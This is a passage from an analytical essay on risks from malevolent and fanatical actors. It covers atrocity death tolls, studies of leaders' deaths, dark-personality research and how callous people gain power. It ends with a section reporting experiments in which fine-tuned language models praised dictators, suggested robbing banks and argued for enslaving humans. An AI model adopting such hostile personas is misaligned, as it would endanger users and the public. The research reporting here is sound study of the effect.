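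| Who did the killing | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | not given | under 3% |
| Fanatical actors under any regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors under any regime | 40 million | 16% |

Non-governmental groups, such as rebel armies, caused the remaining deaths in the split by regime. In the split by motive, about 15 per cent of deaths fall into neither group. Nearly 80 per cent of the deaths caused by fanatical actors, 138 million, occurred under totalitarian regimes, so it is hard to separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the political system using these data.

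These shares are easier to interpret alongside the number of people who lived under each type of regime, and for how long. Most of humanity lived under some form of authoritarian rule for much of the period, so it is not surprising that such regimes account for 30 per cent of the deaths. The 60 per cent share for totalitarian states is more striking because they ruled far fewer people for far less time.

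### What the coding choices could distort

The dataset includes only intentional killing, on the grounds that it reveals what the killers wanted. Famines are the hardest cases to classify. The count includes the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the early 1930s, because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. It excludes the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward (around 30 million deaths) and the famines in British India (25 to 30 million) because nobody appears to have intended the starvation.

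If the Great Leap Forward counts as fanatical and the Indian famines do not, adding both lowers the fanatical share only slightly, from 69 to about 66 per cent. But the share for democracies could rise from under 3 per cent to roughly 10 per cent, if Britain counts as a democracy even though the Indians who starved had no vote there. Excluding famines therefore matters much more to the claim that democracies have killed very few people than to the claim about fanatics.

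The count is also stricter for some events than for others. Twentieth-century figures mostly cover direct violence, but those for the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt and the Congo include deaths from disease and hunger because nineteenth-century records are poor. About half the deaths in the Taiping and Dungan wars were direct, so counting only direct deaths would roughly halve the death tolls for two of the eight fanatical entries.

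The makeup of the top ten also depends on how events are grouped, when the list starts and whether deaths are adjusted for world population. The list counts the Second World War as three events. Counting it as one would leave eight events, six of them fanatical, and two places to fill. The list starts in 1800, so it excludes most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars, a conventional contest between great powers, and reduce the fanatical entries from eight to seven.

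The coding of motives is the weakest part of the analysis. The people who proposed the thesis also classified the events, and they say they are not historians. Their definition of fanaticism includes readiness to use brutal violence, which anyone who orders a mass killing has already shown. This makes the label easier to earn, though it doesn't make the result circular, since Leopold met that condition and still did not count as a fanatic. "Major driver" is also a generous standard, because it requires only that fanaticism be among the handful of most important causes. The essay finds power-seeking and competition in essentially all atrocities, so someone who coded for ambition by the same standard might count it as a major driver of all ten events.

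The percentages also depend heavily on a few cases. The Second World War, Mao's China, Stalin's Soviet Union and the Taiping Rebellion together almost certainly account for more than 100 million deaths. Fanaticism clearly contributed to all four, so the finding that it was involved in most deaths from mass violence is fairly safe. But Hitler, Stalin and Mao are also the main evidence that malevolent personalities matter, and because all three were both fanatical and apparently cruel, it is impossible to tell from their cases whether fanaticism or cruelty mattered more.

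### Leaders who died by chance

A better test of whether leaders matter would replace a country's leader at random and leave everything else alone. Most changes of leader are unsuitable because elections and coups often follow changes in the economy, but deaths from illness or accident come close to random. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, gathered data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, of whom 105 died in office. Jones and Olken excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since assassins may also be responding to events. They had enough data on economic growth to study 57 of the others.

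For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then tested whether the difference was larger than that country's normal ups and downs would produce. They counted changes in either direction, because a death may replace a bad leader with a good one or the reverse, and the average change was in fact close to zero.

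If leaders make no difference, the gap between the two averages has a variance of 2σ² ÷ T, where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth and T is the number of years in each average. Jones and Olken compared the actual gaps with this figure to get a ratio, J, which should be about 1 if leaders don't matter. If each leader's quality is unrelated to his predecessor's, the effect on growth of one standard deviation in leader quality, θ, is given by

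θ² = (J − 1) × σ² ÷ T

J was 1.31. With σ at 6 percentage points and T at 5 years, θ comes to about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is a large effect. For autocrats, J was 1.62 and θ about 2.1 points, and the effect was strongest among those with no political parties or legislature. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. When Jones and Olken repeated the test as if each death had happened five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual, as expected if the deaths caused the changes.

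Jones and Olken relate these results to an old debate about whether leaders shape history. Tolstoy thought so-called great men were labels for events beyond anybody's control, while Thomas Carlyle thought they made history. The findings better fit the view of the sociologist Max Weber that individuals matter where institutions give them room to act. China is the most familiar example, with economic growth of 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards.

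This is good evidence that autocrats matter, but weak evidence about malevolence, because "leader quality" here means anything about a leader that affects growth, including competence and ideology as well as cruelty. Jones and Olken did not look at mass killing. They found no unusual change in wars after leaders' deaths, but wars are rare enough that a change could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

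Other economists doubt that anyone can identify the leaders who made the difference. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated each national leader's contribution to economic growth since 1950 and found few that were statistically significant. Leaders of non-democratic countries were no more likely to have a significant effect than democratic ones. Average growth during a leader's term was largely useless as a guide to the leader's own contribution. Easterly and Pennings accept the earlier finding that leaders matter in general. The two results are compatible because it is possible to show that some leaders affect growth without being able to tell which ones. But the difficulty of identifying them is a reason for caution about judging rulers by what happened during their rule, which is how the biographical argument about atrocities usually proceeds.

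Easterly adds in *Benevolent Autocrats* that growth varies far more within leaders' terms than between leaders, and that most theories treat autocracy as a set of strategic interactions rather than one man carrying out his wishes. It is reasonable to expect individual autocrats to matter more for mass killings such as purges than for growth, though the growth studies cannot confirm it. A good harvest or a change in oil prices can raise growth without the ruler's help, whereas Stalin's purges could not have reached their scale without his approval.

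*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) tests the political effects of assassination by comparing successful and failed attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Although politics may determine whether somebody tries to kill a ruler, the attempt's success depends largely on luck. In November 1939, for example, a bomb in a Munich beer hall went off thirteen minutes after Hitler had left. Jones and Olken found that killing an autocrat led, on average, to a sustained move towards democracy. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts.

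That result suggests that some autocratic institutions depend heavily on one person. However, it compares successful assassination attempts with failed ones, and a ruler who survives an attempt may tighten his control, which would widen the difference even if his death would have changed little. It also does not distinguish cruel autocrats from mild ones, and the death of a fairly decent autocrat might lead to elections too.

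### Personality, ideology or institutions

Althaus and Baumann concede that fanatical ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than individual personalities have. They work on personality anyway, mainly because tens of millions of people already oppose dangerous ideologies or defend political stability and the rule of law. This is an argument about where extra effort would help most, and it does not settle what caused the atrocities.

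They also make the causal argument that an ideology leaves its leaders plenty of room for interpretation. Stalinism, Maoism and North Korea's Juche were all harsher versions of an existing doctrine. And since psychopathy strongly predicts murder, including planned murder, they think it would be odd if it played no part in mass killing. A murderer can act alone, but a genocide needs thousands of participants, most of whom are not psychopaths, so the comparison works better for the person who gives the orders than for those who carry them out.

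One clear advantage of explaining mass killing by ideology is that the evidence predates the crimes. Hitler set out his racial theories and his belief in violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took office. Lenin was advocating a "bloody war of extermination" in 1906. Both men published these beliefs before they held power, so the beliefs cannot have come from the regimes they built. Most of the evidence about dictators' private cruelty, by contrast, comes from later recollections.

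People who think institutions matter most often cite Korea. North and South shared a language and history until the mid-twentieth century, and South Koreans are now more than 20 times richer and far freer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* accepts that institutions are the immediate cause but argues that Kim Il-sung and his ideology created the North's. Kim and his ideology did play that role, but the Soviet occupation put him in power, and South Korea also had authoritarian governments until the late 1980s. Ideology, institutions and foreign patrons all differed between the two states, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

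The long-run record of violence gives the institutional view more support. The same essay cites estimates of 277 to 595 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people in early agricultural societies, compared with 75 in the twentieth century, including the world wars. Homicide rates in developed democracies today are between 1 and 5. Modern ideologies can't be the main reason people kill each other if people killed each other much more often before those ideologies existed. They may still explain why the worst episodes of the less violent twentieth century were so bad.

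Conquerors fit poorly with both the personality and the ideology accounts. Genghis Khan killed on an enormous scale, but the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions, and he seems to have wanted an empire rather than the destruction of an evil enemy. European colonisers often killed because they wanted land and had better weapons. A world without fanatics or sadists would still have had such conquerors, and the obvious remedy would be to spread power widely enough for their victims to fight back. The dataset is a poor test of this because it leaves out the Mongol conquests and much of the colonisation of the Americas, which took place before 1800.

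Some scholars reply that Genghis Khan was a fanatic because he came to believe that Heaven had granted him the right to rule the world, and treated anyone who refused to submit as an enemy, but this is weak evidence of fanaticism. A better reply is that overwhelming power does not always lead to slaughter. The United States had no serious rival for about two decades after the Cold War, and wars between states were rare in that period, so the values of whoever holds power must matter as well.

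A conqueror who is merely indifferent to his subjects has no reason to torture them once he has won. Such conquerors could therefore be responsible for much of history's killing and still add little to the risk of the very worst futures, though they could add a great deal to the risk of terrible but less extreme ones.

It may be a mistake to ask what share of past atrocities each factor explains. If a mass killing requires a ruthless leader, a movement that will follow him and institutions too weak to stop him, then removing any one of these conditions would prevent it, and each is responsible for all the deaths. Priorities should then depend on which conditions people can change.

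### From past harm to permanent harm

History shows that a single regime can kill millions of people within a few years, using trains, rifles and starvation. There is much less historical evidence that such a regime could last forever. Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan lost their wars, the Soviet Union softened after Stalin and collapsed in 1991, and Mao's successors replaced revolutionary zeal with a pragmatic, though still authoritarian, technocracy. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies today. Together they have about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its output.

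No tyranny has been permanent so far. People who fear permanent tyranny would expect this if permanence depends on advanced technology, and so would sceptics, who doubt that a tyranny could become permanent. The historical record therefore can't settle the dispute, but it does mean that the case for permanence has to rest almost entirely on claims about technology.

A temporary tyranny could also do permanent damage by changing what comes after it. Althaus and Baumann suggest that without Stalin and Mao, China would have been less likely to become communist and might have had better relations with the United States, reducing the risk of war or an AI arms race. They call such claims very speculative and point out that the Second World War may have made the world more stable by leading to the United Nations, so even the direction of these long-run effects is uncertain.

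North Korea is the hardest case to explain for anyone who expects tyrannies to decay. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has passed on power twice, without the softening that followed Stalin and Mao. The regime has caused perhaps a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, far too few to rank among the ten worst atrocities. Yet most of its 26 million people are extremely poor, nearly half are malnourished, and guards torture inmates in the state's prison camps. A ranking by death toll captures almost none of this harm, which is the kind a lasting tyranny would be most likely to produce. Still, North Korea is a small country that relies on China, and its regime has lasted only three generations, which is far from permanent.

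## Personality research: how common the traits are and who gains power

Biographies of people who rose to power cannot show how many people with similar traits never did. Personality psychologists measure callousness, sadism and related traits in large samples of ordinary people, and some have also studied whether high scorers are more likely to gain power. Combining these findings gives a rough estimate of how many powerful people have such traits, though the estimate depends heavily on how researchers define and measure them.

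### The Dark Factor

*The Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2018) introduced the idea that the dark traits share a common core, called the Dark Factor or D. It defined D as a general tendency to pursue one's own advantage while disregarding, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so. "Advantage" includes pleasure as well as money and status, so a sadist who enjoys somebody's pain fits the definition. The justifying beliefs vary. One person may see life as a competitive jungle, while another may think that stupid people deserve whatever he does to them.

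The evidence came from 93 statements in existing questionnaires on nine traits, including egoism, spitefulness, psychopathy and sadism. The researchers fitted a statistical model that splits each answer into parts:

answer = average for that statement + a × D + b × specific trait + chance

D is a person's level of the common factor, and a is the loading, which measures how strongly the statement reflects that factor. If a statement about revenge has a loading of 0.6 and one about cheating has a loading of 0.5, D alone would make the two sets of answers correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Software searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations among all 93 statements. A single general factor accounted for much of the pattern, although about a quarter of the statements had low loadings. D also predicted how people behaved in experiments, and adding their scores on the specific traits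 rarely improved the prediction.

The original method was too long for most uses, so Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019) built shorter questionnaires in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*. They started with 184 statements on twelve traits and rewrote about a third of them so that agreeing would not always raise the score. Most of the more than 165,000 participants were volunteers who had read about D in the news and visited a website to learn their score. During the selection stage, each volunteer answered a random subset of the statements. The researchers kept the statements that measured D best, producing questionnaires of 70, 35 and 16 statements.

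The 16-item version, called D16, asks people to rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. Some statements are dark, such as "People who mess with me always regret it", and others are benign, such as "Most people deserve respect". The score is the average rating, with ratings of the benign statements reversed. To check whether scores were related to behaviour, Moshagen and colleagues had 537 people make choices about money and take part in a behavioural test of sadism. In another test, 498 people could cheat to get out of a boring search task. High scorers tended to behave worse in these tests. This is better evidence than a correlation between two questionnaires, though cheating to avoid a dull task is much less serious than cruelty.

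### What a common factor can show

The factor summarises correlations, which can have more than one explanation. Callousness might make it easier to manipulate people, and successful manipulation might make someone despise his victims. Traits that strengthen each other in this way could produce the same general factor without a common cause. Intelligence researchers have had this dispute for decades about their own general factor, which Moshagen and his co-authors use as their model for D.

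The researchers drew the questionnaire's statements from scales that psychologists had already labelled dark and kept the ones that indicated D well, so the final questionnaire's good fit is partly a product of this selection. They also tested it on fresh samples, which guards against chance results but cannot show that a different starting pool of statements would have produced the same core.

Other psychologists doubt that the core is new. One of the six dimensions in a common model of personality is Honesty-Humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. Volmer, Koch and Wolff (2019) describe the criticism that the dark traits share little more than a low score on that dimension. Horsten (2023) defends D in a thesis of five articles, one of which distinguishes it from low Honesty-Humility and another from low Agreeableness. This dispute matters little for estimating risks from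 powerful people, because a dishonest and arrogant person is worrying whichever term psychologists use.

A more serious limitation for that purpose is that D does not distinguish people who do not care about others' suffering from people who enjoy it. Moshagen and colleagues acknowledge that a high scorer might barely notice the harm he does, notice it without caring, or take pleasure in it. Two people could both average 3.5, one through greed and manipulation and the other through spite and sadism. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at their answers to particular statements or use a separate scale for sadism.

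### Psychopathy and narcissism in the general population

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of how common psychopathy is. The researchers pooled 16 samples containing 11,497 adults and estimated a prevalence of 4.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 7.9). The estimate was only 1.2 per cent (0 to 3.7) in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised or its shorter version, and 5.4 per cent (1.9 to 9.5) in studies that used other methods.

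The checklist gives low figures partly because its author developed it with prisoners. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads case files and gives a score out of 40, with 30 as the usual threshold. Several items concern juvenile delinquency, breaches of parole and the variety of crimes committed. A manipulative executive who has never broken the law scores nothing on these, so the checklist could miss the kind of person most likely to gain power.

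Questionnaire studies have a different weakness, because several of them counted people as psychopaths if they scored more than two standard deviations above the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of people score above that point, however kind or callous the population is. Such a threshold is useful for comparing groups, but it cannot show how many people are dangerous.

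The 4.5 per cent figure also averages over very different groups, so it does not describe any actual population. Sanz-García and colleagues found 1.9 per cent in community samples, 8.1 per cent among university students and 12.9 per cent among employees of certain organisations. Seven of the sixteen samples were of students. The community figure is closest to what most people mean by "the general population", and its interval runs from 0 to 5 per cent. Individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 per cent, and almost all of that spread reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance.

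The figure for organisations is weak evidence that psychopaths rise in business, because it comes from three studies with 668 people in total and its interval runs from 3.2 to 24.7 per cent. The participants included purchasing professionals and the staff of an advertising agency, almost half of them in low-level jobs. In the only one of the three studies that used the checklist, Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) assessed 203 American managers and executives and found that about 4 per cent reached the threshold. That is higher than the 1.2 per cent in the pooled checklist studies, but it amounts to about eight people.

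In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) tested how much the definition of psychopathy matters by applying six definitions to the same 682 people. Each definition required a person to differ from the sample's average by at least one standard deviation on a minimum number of traits. The rates were low under all six definitions.

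Estimates for narcissistic personality disorder vary just as much, even within a single survey. Trull and colleagues (2010) analysed interviews with 43,093 American adults, using a diagnostic manual that requires five of nine symptoms, such as grandiosity, a sense of entitlement and a lack of empathy. 6.2 per cent of people qualify if only one symptom has to cause distress or problems at work or in relationships, but only 1.0 per cent do if every symptom counted towards the diagnosis has to. Winsper and colleagues (2020) combined several studies, using the stricter figure from this survey, and estimated 1.9 per cent, with an interval from 0.1 to 5.6.

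The strict rule suits a clinic, which treats people who are struggling, but is less suited to judging who might misuse power. It excludes a narcissist whose grandiosity has never lost him a job or caused him distress, although he is more likely to reach high office than one who is struggling to function.

### What people say they would like to do

Diagnoses are yes-or-no labels placed on traits that vary by degree, so it is also useful to look at what people say about cruelty directly. The largest public set of D16 answers comes from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. These are the unweighted shares who gave the dark answer to four of the statements:

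| Dark answer | Total | Strongest option only |
|---|---|---|
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the cost of going to hell with them | 16.7% | 6.4% |
| Would take a punch so that a disliked person received two | 21.1% | 7.7% |
| Would not feel very uncomfortable about hurting people | 11.8% | 3.6% |
| Does not find it hard to see someone suffer | 11.4% | 3.8% |

Careless answers could explain some of this. A person who clicks at random on a five-point scale will choose "agree" or "strongly agree" 40 per cent of the time. If one respondent in ten did that, random clicking would account for 4 of the 16.7 percentage points on the hell statement, and the rate among careful respondents would be about 14 per cent. Random clicking could explain the whole result only if more than 40 per cent of respondents did it.

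Total scores are much less vulnerable to this problem, because someone who answers sixteen questions at random will usually average close to 3. About 3 per cent of visitors to the website where people can take the test average 4 or more, the score of someone who agrees with every dark statement and disagrees with every benign one. More than two million people have taken the tests there, but a large sample doesn't correct for self-selection, and people who are curious about their dark side may differ from everyone else.

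The Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey of German households, has a better sample and gives a similar impression, though its question is milder. In 2021, about 12 per cent of respondents leaned towards saying that they take revenge when they suffer a serious wrong.

The answers are hard to interpret. Someone who would like to make "some people" suffer may be thinking of a violent former husband, and "go to hell with them" may express anger rather than a considered trade. But people usually want to look decent, even in anonymous surveys, so some who have such wishes will deny them. These errors work in opposite directions, and no one knows which is larger. Questionnaires are least reliable for the people who matter most, because a clever person applying for a powerful job would have good reason to give benign answers.

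### Support for eternal punishment

Althaus and his co-authors asked about a more extreme wish in their six-country survey for *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. Their headline rates count only people who agreed with creating hell, chose "Forever" as the length of the suffering and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. These rates were 11 to 14 per cent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in the other three countries.

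The survey also included two other wordings of the first question. In the first three countries, 7 to 11 per cent of participants said they would create such a system if they could and also gave the extreme answer to the other two questions. In the other countries, 16 to 23 per cent did. The figures were similar when participants were asked whether the world should have such a system. Across all six countries, more than half of participants thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the share at 7 per cent or more.

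Requiring three consistent answers greatly reduces the share of respondents counted. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed with the statement about creating hell, 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. In the United States and Britain, 18 to 20 per cent agreed with the statement taken alone.

Althaus and his co-authors screened out participants who failed either of two attention checks or did not claim to have answered honestly. They also removed people who gave percentages that made little sense, for example that 80 per cent of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 60 per cent deserved eternal pain. A stricter filter left 748 people instead of 1,084, and their answers were roughly similar but somewhat less punitive. This suggests that some of the agreement in the main sample still came from inattentive participants.

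The samples for individual countries are small, averaging about 180 people, so a figure like 12 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points either way. Only 13 per cent of the Pakistani participants passed the screening. If the survey recruited about the same number of people in each country, about 67 Pakistani participants remained, and the 10.5 per cent figure for Pakistan represents seven people.

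The differences between countries are also doubtful. The British and American figures came from one recruitment company, and the figures for the other four countries came from another. Companies attract different people. In the United States, 39 per cent of the first company's participants were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent of the second's. Translation may also have changed what the questions meant.

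Agreement with creating hell correlated at 0.25 with a separate measure of sadism, and at 0.26 to 0.37 with several items on fanaticism. Sadism therefore accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in answers about hell. This suggests that most people who endorse eternal punishment are expressing a belief about justice more than a taste for cruelty, so a test for dark traits would miss many of them.

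These respondents only answered survey questions and did not have to act on their answers. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* concedes that many may have read the questions quickly, taken them as asking whether they disliked evil people, and answered that they did. It also argues that the gap between words and deeds could shrink, because a sufficiently powerful AI system might carry out a wish as soon as its owner expressed it. That is a fair point about how easy the act would be, but people often reconsider when they learn that an answer will have consequences, and the survey could not test whether these respondents would.

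### Dark traits and leadership

People with dark traits seem to want power more than others do. Houston (2019) found that all four dark tetrad traits were associated with a stronger desire for power, especially narcissism and psychopathy. But some of these traits also make power harder to get. Coid and colleagues (2019) linked psychopathy, especially its impulsive and antisocial side, to imprisonment, psychiatric admission and homelessness.

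The broadest evidence on who becomes a leader is *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019), a meta-analysis of 92 independent samples. Psychopathic tendencies had a correlation of about 0.07 with becoming a leader and a very slightly negative one with being an effective leader. They had a clearer negative relationship with transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire their followers and attend to their needs. Men with psychopathic tendencies had a slight advantage in becoming leaders, while women with such tendencies were rated worse as leaders.

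Even a correlation as small as 0.07 can matter more at the top of a hierarchy than in the middle. If psychopathic tendencies and power both follow bell curves with that correlation, people in the top 3 per cent for psychopathy would make up about 4.5 per cent of the most powerful 1 per cent, or one and a half times their share of the population. Among the most powerful one in a million, they would make up about 6 per cent, or twice their share. The correlation would have to be about 0.3 to give them a fivefold advantage in reaching the most powerful 1 per cent.

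These calculations assume that the pattern in ordinary workplaces also holds at the highest levels of power, which is doubtful. The meta-analysis found slightly curved relationships, so the link may differ at the extremes. Few of the leaders it covered had power comparable to that of a head of government, and a company that promotes a bully can usually dismiss him later. Politics in a collapsing state may also reward different people. Colgan (2013) argues that revolutions select leaders who are ambitious, ruthless and tolerant of risk, an effect that would not show up in a study of office managers.

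Narcissism has a somewhat stronger link with leadership. Grijalva and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of about 0.16 with becoming a leader and almost none with leading well. The overlap between narcissism and extraversion explained the link, which suggests that groups choose people who talk confidently and that narcissists often do. Narcissists also tend to make a good first impression that wears off, so they should do better where voters or boards choose leaders after a short acquaintance.

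Babiak and his colleagues found a similar split among the 203 managers they studied. Those with high psychopathy scores came across as good communicators and strategic thinkers but poor team players, and their subordinates rated them badly. Such managers are probably more likely to rise if their superiors alone decide on promotions, because superiors see their charm and strategic thinking, while subordinates can report how they treat people.

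Evidence about politicians is scarce. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave a six-item version of the D questionnaire to candidates for German state parliaments, who scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students had in other research. That is a large difference on a scale from 1 to 5, but students are a poor comparison because candidates are older and more often male, and men tend to score higher on dark traits. The two groups also answered different questions, which might explain some of the difference.

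### Expert ratings of autocrats and presidents

Heads of state rarely fill in personality questionnaires, so some researchers ask experts to rate them. In *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, Nai and Toros (2020) collected expert ratings of more than 150 leaders from around the world, a small minority of them autocrats. Experts rated the autocrats as less agreeable and less emotionally stable than the other leaders, and higher in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

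These ratings share the hindsight problem of dictators' biographies, since the experts know which leaders have jailed their opponents and may rate them as callous for that reason. Experts' political views can also affect their ratings. Nai and Toros could adjust statistically for ideology, but this does not help when experts of every ideology have read the same newspaper reports. Most experts have never met the leader they are rating, and a ruler who wants to frighten his rivals may try to seem more ruthless than he is.

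Historians have rated American presidents in the same way, with more documents to draw on. Watts and colleagues (2013) used expert ratings of 42 presidents and found that the presidents scored higher than the general population on grandiose narcissism, the bold and domineering form of the trait. Those with higher scores tended to rank higher for presidential greatness, but also faced more accusations of unethical behaviour and more attempts in Congress to impeach them.

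With only 42 presidents, correlations below about 0.3 can't be distinguished from chance. The raters also knew which presidents had succeeded, so they may have described conduct as bold that they would have called arrogant in a president who failed. Even if the ratings are right, they apply to people who had to win elections and leave office on time. They suggest that a democracy can put quite narcissistic people in charge, but they don't show that it selects for cruelty.

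### Whether power corrupts

Powerful people might also be unusually callous because power made them so. If so, forecasts based on the share of callous people in the population will underestimate the share among those who have held office for years.

The most famous experiment on this question is one of the least reliable. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners in a mock jail at Stanford University. He stopped the study after six days because some guards had become abusive, and concluded that the situation had changed ordinary young men. Recordings later showed that the organisers had encouraged the guards to be tough, so some guards may have been cruel because they were obeying the organisers.

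The volunteers may not have been ordinary either. Carnahan and McFarland (2007) placed two versions of a newspaper advertisement for a psychological study, only one of which mentioned prison life. People who answered that version scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and lower on empathy, than those who answered the other. If a brief mention of prison life attracts such people, the prospect of commanding a real police force probably does too.

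Bendahan and colleagues (2015) ran a better-controlled test in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. They made some participants leaders, who divided real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that reduced the total for the group. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers, and when they had more freedom over how to divide the money. Because the researchers assigned the amount of power, the difference cannot have come from selfish people seeking out the stronger positions.

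The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Those who had earlier scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This counts against relying only on choosing good people. However, the leaders' misconduct was taking more than their share of small sums in a laboratory, which is very different from ordering an arrest.

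DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found that the effect of power depends on how much a person cares about being moral. Participants wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Each then took between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool, knowing that it would run out if everyone took too much. After writing about an ordinary day, people took about 6.5 points. After writing about power, those who cared little about being a moral person took about 7.5, while those who cared a great deal took about 5.5. This suggests that power lets people act more fully on the values they already have. But the participants were only recalling power, and psychologists have failed to reproduce many other experiments in which a short writing task was supposed to change behaviour.

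The experiments show that power can make people more selfish within an hour or so, but not that it can turn a kind person into a sadist. No ethical experiment could test the effects of twenty years of absolute rule.

### How many powerful people have such traits

The share of powerful people with a trait depends on how common the trait is and how much it helps or hinders people in gaining power. In a population of 100,000 where 3 per cent have the trait, 3,000 people have it and 97,000 do not. Three per cent is about the proportion of website visitors who average 4 or more on the D questionnaire. If one in a thousand people without the trait gains power, 97 of them do. If people with the trait are five times as likely to gain power, 15 of them do, and they hold 15 of the 112 positions, or about 13 per cent.

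In general, with b as the base rate and k as the advantage:

share = (b × k) ÷ (b × k + 1 − b)

The next table applies this to several of the base rates from the research, with advantages ranging from a handicap to a tenfold benefit:

| Base rate | Half as likely to gain power | 1.5 times as likely | 5 times as likely | 10 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (psychopathy, checklist) | 0.6% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 10.8% |
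| 3% (D score of 4 or more) | 1.5% | 4.4% | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| 4.5% (psychopathy, all methods) | 2.3% | 6.6% | 19.1% | 32.0% |
| 16.7% (agreement with the hell statement) | 9.1% | 23.1% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

The rows use different definitions, so they estimate different quantities. Someone who scores far below the checklist's threshold might still agree with the hell statement after a bad divorce. Milder definitions cover more people but do less to help predict what those people would do with power.

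The fivefold advantage is an assumption that the workplace research does not support. A correlation of 0.07 suggests an advantage of roughly 1.5 times, and the column for that figure gives 4.4 per cent at a base rate of 3 per cent. Larger advantages could arise if selection happens repeatedly. If politicians must win three successive contests, and those with the trait are 1.7 times as likely to win each one, they end up with almost a fivefold advantage. A further stage that halves their relative chances, perhaps because former colleagues speak up, would reduce the advantage to about two and a half times.

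If power also corrupts, the share of powerful people with the trait grows after they take office. If 13.4 per cent already have the trait when they take office and 5 per cent of the rest acquire it there, the total would be just under 18 per cent. Nobody has measured how many acquire it in office, but selection would still account for most of the total unless that share were much higher than 5 per cent.

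The chance that someone in power has the trait also depends on how many people hold power. With a single ruler, it is 13.4 or 4.4 per cent, depending on which estimate of the trait's share is used. If ten people hold power independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them has the trait is 76 per cent at the higher share and 36 per cent at the lower. Ten power-holders are safer than one if the other nine can stop a malevolent member, but more dangerous if any one of them can do irreversible harm alone.

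## Experiments: whether AI systems can acquire malicious tendencies

Psychopathy and sadism persist in some people, which suggests that these traits once helped people survive or reproduce, at least in some circumstances. In 2020 Althaus and Baumann conjectured that training could favour similar traits in AI systems, much as it might favour a readiness to reject low offers in the earlier bargaining example. They were especially concerned about training in which many AI systems interact, though they were unsure how far the concept of malevolence applies to machines.

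There were no experiments to cite when the conjecture was made. Researchers have since produced hostile behaviour in language models many times, but the models mostly learned it from examples of bad answers, not through competition as the conjecture proposed.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The 6,000 examples were requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, in which it praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued for enslaving humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

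Most answers were still normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight questions they had selected, and in 6 per cent on 48 they had preregistered. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish was excluded.

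In the most informative control, the examples used nearly the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The hostility largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The model seems to have responded to what the original examples implied about an assistant that would give its user dangerous code without being asked.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Each set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not. When somebody asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. The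 effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in a reasoning model that OpenAI rewarded for wrong answers without showing it any examples.

In these studies, "misaligned" covers more than malice. Wang and colleagues counted responses as misaligned if they showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, but also if they promoted illegal or unethical acts. Of their 44 test questions, ten were about health, and only eight were about seeking power or about the respondent's opinion of humans. A model could therefore get a high misalignment score largely by giving dangerous advice.

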